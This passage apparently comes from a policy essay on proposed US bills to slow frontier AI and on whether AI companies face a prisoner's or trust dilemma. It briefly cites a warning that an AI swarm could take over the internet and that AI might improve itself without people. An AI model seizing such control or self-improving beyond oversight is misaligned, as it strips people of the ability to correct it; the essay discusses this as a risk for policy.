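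### The bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would affect the pace of AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the first three in the table, and Reason magazine covers the fourth.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
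| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligence and its listed precursors, and pause advanced development | Introduced in September; not law |

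Only the last two deal directly with how fast developers may go, since a developer can still build on an unreleased model.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until July 2028. Amodei warned that a swarm capable of taking over the internet could appear between March and September 2027. A ban could also come too late. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

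Amodei's second essay proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but is not persuaded by the strategy behind them. In his view, a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example encourages its competitors to race too.

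### Which game were they playing?

There are at least three possible explanations for why the companies slowed down so little despite so much agreement. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted to race even if the others slow down. They may be in a trust dilemma, where each would slow down if it were assured that the others would too. Or they may not want to slow down at all, and calls to slow down may have been useful for publicity or for influencing regulation.

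Martin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But wanting assurance fits a trust dilemma better, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would race even if it had that assurance.

I think the trust dilemma is slightly more likely than either alternative to explain the companies' behavior. They have mostly asked for what players in a trust dilemma lack: outsiders who can check on them, a shared measure, and permission to talk to each other. OpenAI gave away information that could help its rivals, and Anthropic responded by doing the same. But everything the companies have done so far either required fairly little sacrifice or was in their own interest anyway, so a company that only wanted to look responsible could have done most of it too. Their continued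 releases don't help distinguish the three explanations, since we would expect to see releases this soon under all of them.

The American government is in a different position. Trump didn't say that he would slow down if he could trust China, and better verification wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. This limits what the companies can achieve, because only governments can make binding rules at home or reach an agreement with China.

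These explanations predict different behaviour in the future:

| What might happen | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Talk without change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators confirm that one company has slowed its research | Rivals carry on or speed up | Rivals slow down too | Rivals carry on |
| Regulators allow companies to discuss limits | They agree on limits but break them unless there are penalties | They agree on limits and keep them | They find another reason to wait |
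| Congress is about to vote on a speed limit for everyone | Companies support it | Companies support it | Companies try to weaken or delay it |

The first test requires internal figures from several companies, including how much computing power each uses to develop its next model. Anthropic has started to publish such figures, but one company's figures can't show how its rivals respond. An opportunity to run the test may come soon, because OpenAI expects to have to pause again.
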